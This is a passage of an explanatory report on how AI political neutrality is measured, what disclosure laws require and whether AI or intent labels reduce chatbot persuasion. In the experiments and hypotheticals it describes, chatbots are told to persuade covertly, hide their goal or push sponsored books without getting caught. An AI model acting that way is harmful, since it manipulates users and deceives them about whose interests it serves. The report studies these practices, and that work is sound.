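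Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked a different question: do people find their own view in the answer? About 1,200 Americans wrote down their opinions on political and personal questions, voted on one another's statements and rated replies from eight models. The researchers grouped people by their votes and counted a group's view as covered if its members said, on average, that a reply mostly represented them. If $W$ is the set of views on a question and $C$ the set the reply covers, its score is

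$$\frac{|C|}{|W|}.$$

The study found six views on gun control. A reply that covered only two of them, support for stricter laws (held by 61% of people) and a mixed position (held by 5%), would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting the views by popularity would double the score to 0.66. Across all questions, the models' average unweighted scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Even when pooled, the best replies from all eight models covered only 69% of the views.

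This result conflicts with the perceived-slant study. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) notes that models with better coverage tend to score somewhat worse on neutrality. Mentioning an unpopular view may make its supporters feel represented but make everyone else suspicious.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human raters. On the political questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly predicted their ratings well. But it ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first of the eight models for coverage, while the human raters ranked that model seventh.

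### Measuring the effect on opinions

An answer can look fair and still move people in a way they would regret. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the effect of talking to an AI with that of taking part in a deliberative poll. The comparison is based on the idea that people who disagree about a policy might still agree on a fair way to make up their minds about it.

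The researchers took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, which had 2,460 participants. Half of the topics concerned chatbots and came from Meta's forum. The rest covered taxes, benefits, voting, climate and energy. The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans, who rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to one of six models for about ten minutes and rated the proposals again. A quarter of them, the control group, talked about travel instead. The models had instructions only to act as discussion partners, unlike those in most persuasion experiments.

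About 44% of those who discussed the topic said the conversation had changed their views. Ratings moved up or down by an average of 0.94 points on the national issues and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. The more support a proposal had gained in the deliberative polls, the more it tended to gain after conversations with AI. This association held for the national issues (p = 0.02) and for the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01), but not in the control group (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). The low p-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure how closely the two sets of changes match.

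The results for polarisation were less encouraging. In the original polls, deliberation reduced the spread of opinion (its standard deviation) by about 0.13 points. After the AI conversations, it rose by 0.11 on the national issues and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals. The rise was statistically significant, but it didn't differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the AI conversations.

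Suppose two people rate a proposal 3 and 7. A deliberative poll moves them to 5 and 6, while an assistant leaves the first at 3 and moves the second to 8. The average is 5.5 in both cases, but the two people end up one point apart after the poll and five points apart after using the assistant. A test based on averages can't distinguish these outcomes. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain the difference, though they didn't test this. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary AI brought people with opposite leanings closer together, so it is too early to say that AI conversations generally polarise people.

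The six models had similar effects, even though people found some much more accurate and enjoyable than others. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt call this encouraging. The similarity could also mean that the models share a slant. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed modest differences between the models.

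Kroner Dale and colleagues don't want developers to train models to match the polls, because an assistant could move people in the "right" direction with faulty arguments. They treat a match as reassuring and a zero or negative correlation as a warning. The polls also depend on editorial choices, since experts choose the briefing material, and they go out of date. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

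### One accurate answer, several results

Suppose a user asks who won the 2020 US presidential election. An accurate reply is that Joe Biden won, and that neither the courts nor the recounts found fraud that would have changed the result. Many Republicans have told pollsters that they don't believe his victory was legitimate.

| Test | Probable result |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's grading | A pass, if the grading model treats the result as settled |
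| Anthropic's paired prompts | A low score, if the model argues that Biden won but won't argue as strongly that Trump did |
| Perceived slant | A Democratic slant, according to many Republicans |
| Equal approval | A lower ranking than a vaguer answer might get |
| DeliberationBench | Unknown, since its polls didn't ask |

Suppose 90% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans approve of the accurate answer, while 55% of each party approve of a vaguer one, that the result remains disputed. Neither answer has higher approval in both parties, so judging neutrality by equal approval favours the vaguer one, even though it misleads everybody.

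Stray and colleagues limit their definition to disputes over values, so this isn't a fair criticism of their experiment. They expect people to object to misleading answers, which would push an assistant towards the facts, but they leave that for future research. Such objections seem least likely to work where one party already believes the falsehood.

### Is neutrality impossible?

Fisher and colleagues argue that no test could find a perfectly neutral answer because none exists. The political centre is a position too, and being neutral means favouring values such as tolerance and civility. Nobody can fully know a developer's intentions or predict all the effects of an answer. Neutrality is also technically difficult, since people with opinions write the training data and rate the replies. A model that is neutral on average can still give a biased reply, because it picks its words partly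 at random.

"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" concludes that developers should approximate neutrality, and describes eight ways to do so. In a single reply, an assistant can refuse to answer, avoid the question, present all reasonable views or label its own bias. Developers can also design the whole system to treat all users alike or to reflect each user's politics, or they can publish its leanings. The eighth way is to offer many assistants with different biases.

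Measuring neutrality isn't hopeless, even though the claim that perfect neutrality is impossible is convincing. People can recognise a bribed judge without having seen a perfectly fair trial. Similarly, anyone who compares the answer the landlords paid for with one that also reports the benefit to protected tenants can tell which is more slanted, without first finding a neutral point.

A bigger problem with approximation is that the eight methods don't all approximate the same thing. "More neutral" is meaningful only once somebody has said what the assistant should treat equally. Treating every user alike is the opposite of reflecting each user's politics, yet a company could adopt either, call it progress towards neutrality and choose a test that supports the claim.

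Their own experiment illustrates this. They chose the best kind of reply for each type of question, then had GPT-4o classify several models' replies. For questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they wanted a direct answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several perspectives 68.8% of the time. They count that as a departure from the right approach, though a government that rejects some of those rights might call it neutral. GPT-4o came closest to the researchers' choices overall, but it was also the grader, and human checkers agreed with its classifications only 75% of the time.

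They also propose a "Political Nutrition Label" that would show a model's bias on separate dimensions, such as economic and social views, with a different label for each country. This would mislead less than a single score, but they leave open who would decide what goes on the label.

### Who decides that a matter is settled?

Avoiding false balance, which Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism", requires someone to decide which questions are still open, and every test includes a way to decide. OpenAI's grader checks for "legitimate" viewpoints. DeliberationBench relies on the organisers and experts behind each poll. Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept a view as reasonable if there is some inconclusive evidence for it or if large parts of the population hold it, so a refuted claim can count as reasonable if it is popular enough.

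Stray and colleagues suggest a formula for choosing which sides of an issue an answer should include. If an answer has room for $k$ views in a population of $n$ people, any like-minded group of at least $n/k$ people deserves representation. With room for four views, a quarter of the population would be enough. This is a fair way to choose sides in a dispute over carbon taxes, but if it were applied to the cause of global warming, a false claim could become a legitimate side if enough people believed it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that any list of viewpoints depends on who proposed them and who judged them defensible.

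Declaring a question settled too early is also a mistake. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that people had made the virus that causes COVID-19. It lifted the ban three months later, while the virus's origin was still under investigation. An assistant that followed the same rule would have misled its users about how much scientists knew, yet it would have scored well on a test that treated the rule as correct.

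The best compromise is to check accuracy first and balance second. Evaluators would divide a question into claims, publish their evidence for each one they treat as settled and what would change their minds, and test for balance only on the rest. They would treat rent control's usual effects on rents and supply as settled, but test for balance on whether those effects are worthwhile. Stray and colleagues object that facts and values are often entangled, partly because people disagree about which sources to trust. Some cases will therefore remain difficult, but publishing the evidence at least gives critics something specific to challenge.

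### How to choose between the tests

Researchers could compare the tests by running them on models built with known slants. One version of an assistant would leave out rent control's benefits to protected tenants, another would leave out its costs to other renters, and a third would report both. A fourth would express doubt about well-established facts. The people running each test would score all four versions without knowing which was which.

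Thousands of people with opposing politics would then use these assistants. The researchers would then test what the participants had learned, using factual questions that experts on both sides had accepted in advance. They would also show participants the missing evidence and the hidden instructions, and ask whether they stood by any change of mind.

A test would be preferable to the others if its scores better predicted who ended up misinformed or wanted to reverse a change of mind. Its predictions would have to hold for people on both sides, and for new topics and new models. If an AI grader caught the omissions that people's ratings of slant missed, that would favour grading the answers. If DeliberationBench gave the one-sided and complete versions the same score because both moved average opinion equally, that would count against DeliberationBench.

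Even a clear result would persuade only people who think an assistant's main duty is to leave its users well informed. Stray and colleagues care more about having a source that both sides trust, so they could accept the result and still prefer equal approval.

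## What disclosure laws now require

Lawmakers have mostly required companies to disclose certain facts and left people to judge an AI's answers for themselves, rather than defining a neutral answer. The newest laws mostly concern identity disclosure, which means telling people that they are talking to an AI or reading text that an AI wrote. No general law requires intent disclosure, which would also tell people what the AI has been instructed to make them believe or do, and how. Some older advertising rules come close.

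### That it is an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires the provider of a chatbot to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, no later than their first interaction with it. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 50*, makes an exception where this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". A provider is any organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A housing website with its own branded assistant would normally count, even if it rents the model from OpenAI.

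The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. It did not change the substance of the transparency duties, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. It amended only one paragraph of Article 50, the one on codes of practice. Providers whose systems were on the market before August 2 have until December 2 to start adding machine-readable marks to AI-generated content.

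National authorities do most of the enforcing. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to notify users that a chatbot is an AI. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". One prominent notice will usually do, but companion chatbots and systems that give health, legal or financial advice will probably need to repeat it. The system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks. These requirements cover only the system's "artificial, non-human nature", so a company can comply without disclosing whose interests the chatbot serves.

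The guidelines go further for AI agents, which must disclose the person they are acting for. That is close to naming a sponsor, but Article 50 itself doesn't state this requirement, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

Article 50 also requires organisations to label AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, including politics, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Businesses that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it, but they don't have to explain its purpose. The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as a voice or a face, so this duty doesn't apply when an assistant infers from what a tenant types that she is worried.

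The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 50. Several states have passed narrower laws.

| Law | Who must tell the user | When | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's bot law (2019) | Anyone using a bot to deceive people into buying something or to influence their vote | During the exchange | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| California's SB 243 (2026) | Operators of companion chatbots | If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human; for known minors, always, with reminders every three hours | Users can sue for $1,000 per violation, or their actual losses if higher |
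| New York's companion law (2025) | Operators of AI companions | At the start, then every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day |
| Utah's AI disclosure law (2024, revised 2025) | Businesses dealing with consumers | When a customer clearly asks; at the outset for licensed professionals in high-risk exchanges | Up to $2,500 per violation |

SB 243 is mainly about loneliness, self-harm and children. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not those that only provide customer service. California's older bot law is the only one of the four that ties disclosure of a bot's identity to persuasion, but a campaign can comply by having its bot disclose that it is a bot.

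### That somebody paid

The rules on paid recommendations are much older than chatbots and don't depend on the technology. In the United States, passing off an advertisement as independent advice is a deceptive practice under Section 5 of the FTC Act. FTC staff told search engines in 2013 to distinguish paid results from ordinary ones, audibly if a voice assistant reads them out. In 2023 they wrote that people should also know if a chatbot is steering them towards a product because of a commercial relationship.

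The duty to disclose falls on the advertiser and often on the company that presents the advertisement. People must see the disclosure before the advertisement misleads them. A first violation usually leads to an order to stop, and fines of more than $50,000 per violation generally apply only if the company violates that order.

A Utah law that covers only mental health chatbots is about as close as American law comes to requiring intent disclosure. If such a chatbot recommends a product during a conversation, it must identify the recommendation as an advertisement and disclose any deal behind it.

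EU consumer law bans companies from hiding payments that raise a product's ranking in a consumer's search results. It defines a search broadly enough to include a question typed into a shopping assistant. For violations that affect consumers in several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in those countries. A company can also break EU consumer law with accurate information, since the Court of Justice has held that such information may mislead people if its presentation distorts their decision.

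These rules protect people as customers. American and European law would both probably apply if a mattress company secretly paid an assistant to recommend its mattress. But if a landlords' association pays for an answer against rent control, nobody is selling anything to the tenant who reads it, so a regulator would have to argue that the website misled her by presenting the assistant as impartial. The FTC's 2026 proposal relies on roughly that theory.

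### Who is behind a political message

The EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, fully in force since October 10, 2025, comes closer to requiring disclosure of what the tenant needs to know. It defines political advertising to include messages designed to influence a law as well as an election, so an advertisement against a rent cap can count.

The sponsor must declare the advertisement as political, and the publisher must label it wherever people see it. The label names the sponsor and the vote or law in question, and leads to a fuller notice with details such as the amount paid. If the sponsor used personal data to choose the audience, people are entitled to know the main criteria and logic behind the choice. Online targeting requires their explicit consent, and profiling them by political opinion or other sensitive data is illegal. Fines can reach 6% of annual income or turnover.

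*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) notes that the regulation "does not govern AI chatbots", but proposes it as a model for chatbot rules because it deals with purpose, whereas Article 50 deals only with identity. A lawyer might still argue that the regulation covers a sponsor's message inside a chatbot's reply, since its definition includes messages spread "by any means". But the regulation assumes there is a distinct advertisement to label, and an assistant can mix a sponsor's points into an answer that is mostly its own.

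Strict disclosure rules can also push political advertising into other channels. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU in autumn 2025, and Meta called the new requirements unworkable. Some sponsors may now look for channels where the regulation doesn't clearly apply.

American rules are narrower. Federal election law requires a "paid for by" notice on many online advertisements about candidates, but usually not on a message asking a city councillor to vote against rent control. Some states have their own rules for ballot measures and lobbying.

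### What the developer told its model

Neither of the two best-known American laws on advanced AI requires a developer to publish a behaviour specification like OpenAI's Model Spec, so a developer could comply with either while secretly training its model to oppose rent control. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a short report with each new model, covering its intended uses and any restrictions on them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires a safety framework. Fines under both laws can reach $1 million for a first violation.

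The EU asks for more but shows the public less. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the chapter on safety applies to the most powerful models. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, explains that signatories must describe four things:

- the principles the model should follow
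- how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions
- which topics it should refuse
- its system prompt

This is essentially a compulsory behaviour specification, but developers send it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires them to publish only a summary of their reports, with sensitive commercial information removed, and only where publishing it helps to assess or reduce large-scale risks.

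Chan argues that a developer has to submit the system prompts for all its own products, because they can differ in ways that matter. Grok 4's chat prompt, for instance, included an instruction to take a non-partisan view when a user tried to force a partisan answer, but the prompt for customers building their own software did not. Chan thinks the code probably doesn't cover prompts written by those customers, because a developer can't foresee them when it releases a model. On that reading, the AI Office would not receive an instruction written by a housing website.

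OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign still has to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Banning manipulation

Disclosure doesn't excuse everything. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned some manipulation outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, the highest in the Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions, all of which must hold:

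1. Someone sells, launches or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. Those techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

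The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a company can break the Act's ban on manipulative AI without intending to manipulate anyone. One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that persuades people to exercise without rest or water until someone has a heart attack. The ban would apply to a well-meaning provider that hadn't taken proper precautions. A chatbot that openly identifies itself as an AI can still break the ban.

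The third condition excludes ordinary persuasion, and the fourth excludes most political influence. The Commission is mainly concerned with physical, psychological and financial harms. It asks how severe they are, how many people they affect, how vulnerable those people are and whether the damage is reversible. It mentions harm to society mostly as something that can accompany harm to individuals.

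Suppose an AI assistant's manipulative answer persuades a tenant to vote against a rent cap that would have saved her €1,200 a year. She loses that money only if the cap fails, and her vote almost certainly won't decide that. Regulators would have a better case if the assistant had influenced thousands of voters, but they would have to prove that it changed the result.

The code of practice is better suited to politics because it defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They have to estimate the risk, decide whether it is acceptable, reduce it if it isn't, and report to the AI Office by the time they release the model.

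OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025 and announced three months later that it would sign this code, so it now has to assess a risk it had stopped tracking as severe. How to do this is still unsettled. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the signatories' taskforce spent part of its third meeting on how to identify manipulation scenarios. The code has signatories assess what a model could enable, so it is better suited to detecting a propaganda tool than a mild slant in everyday answers.

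### How much American law can compel

An American legislature that wanted to copy the EU's rules, or go beyond them, would have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. The most permissive test comes from the 1985 Supreme Court case *Zauderer*. Ohio required lawyers who advertised "no fee unless we win" to add that losing clients might still owe court costs. The Court upheld the rule because the information was factual and uncontroversial, concerned the lawyers' own services, and helped prevent deception without imposing an undue burden.

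A notice that says "this is an AI" or "this is an advertisement" should pass that test easily. A notice about personalisation may pass too. New York requires shops to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price, and in October 2025 a federal judge dismissed a retailers' challenge to that law.

Courts are stricter when the required disclosure involves a contested subject. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made anti-abortion pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that another California law probably violated the First Amendment. That law required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. California defended it as a transparency measure, but the court found that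 it forced companies to reveal their opinions on politically charged questions. A law requiring developers to describe their assistants' political bias would face much the same objection.

Sponsors of political messages also have some protection from disclosure rules. In 1995 the Supreme Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, an Ohio woman fined for handing out anonymous leaflets against a school tax, though it upheld disclosure rules for election advertising in *Citizens United* (2010). Requiring the publisher to disclose the sponsor can be even harder. Maryland required websites, including those of newspapers, to publish details of the political advertisements they carried, but a federal appeals court barred the state from enforcing the law against the newspapers that sued.

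System prompts are the hardest case to predict. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories favour disclosing them because they are existing facts. But companies can argue that prompts are trade secrets, and xAI made a similar argument in December 2025 when it sued over a California law requiring summaries of training data. Developers will have a stronger objection if courts come to treat an assistant's answers as editorial speech, because the Supreme Court remarked in 1979 that a law would be unconstitutional if it opened the editorial process to official examination merely to serve the public interest.

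A rule limited to advice that a company markets as impartial would have the best chance, because it would prevent deception about a product. It would also protect users where they most need it.

### One hidden instruction

Suppose a housing website offers the same assistant in Berlin and Los Angeles. A landlords' association pays the website to add a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to stress the drawbacks of rent control when users ask about it, and not to mention the instruction. The assistant makes no false statements.

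| Rule | What it would bring into the open | What the tenant still wouldn't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 50 | That she is talking to an AI | The instruction and the payment |
| SB 243 | Nothing, because the assistant isn't a companion | Everything |
| California's bot law | At most, that it is a bot | The instruction and the payment |
| Advertising law | The payment, if a regulator shows that the website sold the assistant as impartial | Probably the exact instruction |
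| Regulation 2024/900, if it applied | The association's name, the law it opposes and any targeting | The evidence left out of the answer |
| EU code of practice | The developer's own rules and prompts, to the AI Office | The website's prompt |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer's plans for preventing catastrophes | Everything about this answer |
| Article 5(1)(a) | Nothing directly, though it could ban the practice if significant harm were likely | Everything, unless regulators acted and published their findings |

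In Berlin, the tenant can count on a notice that she is talking to an AI, but in Los Angeles she may not get one. The Commission's guidelines require a straight answer if she asks whether it is an AI, but not if she asks whether anyone told it to oppose rent control. She would learn more if the association messaged her through its own AI agent, because the agent would have to disclose whom it was acting for.

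Suppose instead that no one pays, and the developer's executives add the instruction because they dislike rent control. There would be no payment for advertising law to expose, and Regulation 2024/900 would be even harder to apply. If the executives put the instruction in the system prompt when they release the model, the AI Office should receive it. If they add it later, the office might not hear about it for months. A developer has to update its report promptly if something materially undermines its risk assessment, but otherwise an update is due only every six months under the code, and only for the developer's most capable models. An instruction could be gone before the next update, since the one that protected Musk and Trump from criticism in February 2025 was removed within days.

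The executives could also have the model trained to prefer answers that stress the drawbacks. On Chan's reading, the developer has to describe an intended behaviour in detail only if it significantly affects large-scale risks, and the developer could argue that a slant on housing policy doesn't. The slant wouldn't appear in the system prompt, so even a law that made every prompt public wouldn't reveal it.

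## Whether telling users changes how they respond

Disclosure laws rest on the assumption that people will use what they learn. Article 50 guarantees the tenant in Berlin a notice that she is talking to an AI, but experiments suggest that this notice will barely change how much the assistant sways her. Telling her what the website has instructed the assistant to persuade her of would probably have a larger effect, but the evidence for that comes mainly from one experiment, and a comparable warning to shoppers had no clear effect.

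### An AI label and a fuller notice

In the last week of July 2026, days before Article 50 began to apply, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults chat with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. The bot ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and used the fact-heavy prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also instructed the bot not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them.

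About a third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, then a banner throughout the chat. The rest saw the same card with an intent disclosure. The disclosure gave the position the bot would argue for, its method, the opening of its instructions and the order to hide its goal. Their banner read "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". The bot had no information about which notice people had seen, so it couldn't adapt to it.

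Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, by 13.1 with the AI label and by 6.3 with the intent disclosure.

Two similar averages don't prove that a label is useless, because an experiment can easily miss a modest effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore ran an equivalence test. Before collecting any data, they set limits of 3.7 points in either direction, within which they would treat the label as making no practical difference. They then tested whether they could rule out a fall of at least 3.7 points and, separately, a rise of at least 3.7. Both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval fits inside the limits. After adjusting for people's starting opinions, they estimated the label's effect, $\Delta$, at 0.06 points, and the interval fitted easily:

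$$-3.7 < -1.97 \le \Delta \le 2.08 < 3.7.$$

The label may have done something, then, but probably no more than about two points' worth.

The most likely reason is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 98% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% remembered a label that hadn't been there. The intent disclosure gave people new information. Those who saw it rated the conversation as more manipulative and reported arguing against it more in their heads. 15.5% of them openly disagreed with the bot at least once, compared with 7.1% of those who saw no notice. They didn't become significantly angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages, so they weren't just giving up on the conversation.

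The survey presented the bot as working for a campaign, and disclosing the bot's intent also hurt the campaign's reputation. People who saw the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, by about a third of a point on seven-point scales. The AI label alone had neither effect. A landlords' association therefore has two reasons not to disclose its instructions.

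Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the intent disclosure mattered, because they tested all the parts together. They also used only one model and one style of argument, and chose policies on which people had proved fairly easy to persuade. Participants had to stay for two exchanges, so the experiment would miss the effect on voters who would close the window as soon as they saw the notice.

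The notice may also have made the point of the study fairly obvious. Someone who has just read that a bot is meant to change her mind may be reluctant to admit that it did. If so, the true reduction is smaller than the reported one.

### Choosing a book

The comparable warning to shoppers comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly picked a fifth of the books each person saw and marked them as sponsored, although no publisher had paid. Some people used an ordinary search page, and the others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

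Participants later chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books had been sponsored and let everyone choose again.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after the debrief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
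| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot with orders to push sponsored books | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasive chatbot, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot with orders to push sponsored books without getting caught | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | −5.2 points |

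Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Nearly all of the increase came from the instruction to persuade, rather than from chat itself. Hiding that intent made the bot less effective, because it had to describe the books more evenly. It still led far more people to pick sponsored books than the search page did, and few of them noticed.

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named as favoured that were in fact sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias. The score of 35.1% is low given that the labels were clearly visible, but it probably understates how many people saw them. The survey asked whether people had noticed "any bias", and someone who sees an honest label may not think of it as bias.

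The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels together. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so no effect was detected, but this is much weaker evidence of no effect than the equivalence result for the AI label. The persuasive bot had beaten chance by 41 points. The best estimate is that disclosure removed about a seventh of that advantage, but it could have removed more than a third.

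The comparison is also less well controlled, because the labelled group took part a few weeks after the unlabelled one and its bot had different instructions. That bot had information about the labels and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

The debrief suggests that the labels left out something people cared about. About 38% of the people who had talked to a persuasive bot initially kept their book, and about 33% did so afterwards. The fall was as large among those who had seen labels all along. Still, most people who had kept their book stuck with it, which suggests that they quite liked it. (They eventually received its price in cash because the researchers couldn't deliver the e-books, but nobody knew that when choosing.)

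Salvi and colleagues also studied how the bots persuaded people. Adding caveats to the four unsponsored books and describing them flatly were the best predictors of success. These are correlations, since each bot chose its own tactics. But if these tactics caused the success, much of the steering was in how the bots described the unsponsored books, which would explain why a label on the sponsored one did so little.

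### When people think a human is talking

The chatbot users in Britain knew they were talking to a machine, but readers of a written message often don't know who wrote it, so a label gives them more information. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some readers were told that an "expert AI model" had written it, others were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

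Among people who saw no label, only 31% believed an AI was the author, while 39% believed a human was. So the AI label gave many readers new information, but it made no significant difference. Support rose by 9.74 points on average, and the gap between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 2.0. Prior knowledge therefore can't fully explain why identity disclosure fails. Readers who learn that a machine wrote a good argument may see no reason to reject it, especially if the machine is labeled an expert.

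Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI rather than a human. Gallegos and colleagues instead measured whether people changed their minds, which is different from how persuasive they judged an argument to be.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another dubious belief they held. Some were told they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert", which made no significant difference to how much their confidence in the belief fell. But only 45% of the expert group clearly described their partner as human afterwards, and 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't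 change the result.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate disguise. The final sample was 554 British and American adults with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines. The researchers told some of them that their chat partner was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. The software added delays and occasional spelling mistakes. Confidence in a COVID-19 conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they believed they were talking to a human.

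People also saw the supposed human as more neutral, which may explain the gap. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the source matters more for health, and that people may have grown warier of AI since the earlier experiment. Another possible explanation is that they excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left an unusually trusting group, although they found no difference in starting beliefs.

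Telling people that they are talking to an AI may therefore be useful against impersonation, even though it does little in a window that is obviously a chatbot's. A campaign that texts voters under a human name could lose influence if it had to identify the sender as an AI.

### Why the two main experiments differ

The book experiment's warning disclosed that the chatbot would promote certain products, so the experiment doesn't fit neatly with the conclusion that disclosing intent works and disclosing identity fails. The experiments also differed in several other ways.

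| | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Salvi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What people learned | The bot's goal, method and instructions, including the order to hide its goal | That the bot would promote some books, and which ones |
| Task | Discuss a policy the researchers had assigned | Find a book they wanted to read |
| Stakes | None for the participant | A book worth $3 to $10 |
| Outcome | Movement on a 100-point scale | Whether they picked a sponsored book |
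| Did the bot know about the disclosure? | No | Yes |

The content of the notice is one plausible explanation. Learning that a bot was instructed to hide its purpose gives a person reason to distrust everything it writes, whereas a "Sponsored" label gives reason to doubt one book. Sponsorship is also familiar and not very alarming.

The task could matter just as much. Someone looking for a novel wants a recommendation and loses little by taking a sponsored one, particularly from a catalogue of highly rated books, whereas someone who hasn't asked for help with a policy may resent being pushed. The stakes were low in both experiments, so we can't learn much from either about how people would respond to a paid recommendation for a mortgage or a medicine.

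Measuring different outcomes could also make similar reactions look different. Suppose a reader would rate the sponsored book 5 out of 10 and its best rival 6. The bot's pitch raises the sponsored book to 9, and she picks it. If a disclosure halves the effect of the pitch, the book reaches only 7, but she still picks it. The disclosure's effect would therefore appear in a study of ratings but not in a study of choices.

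The published results can't separate these explanations, because the experiments differ in all these respects at once. The wide interval in the book experiment makes it harder still. I think the content of the notice and the task are the most plausible explanations, but neither experiment tested this.

### Notices that people stop reading

Each participant saw a notice once, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr made theirs hard to miss. The effect might not last among people who use assistants every day, since they could learn to ignore the notices as many people ignore cookie banners. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr name this habituation as a limitation of their study but didn't test it.

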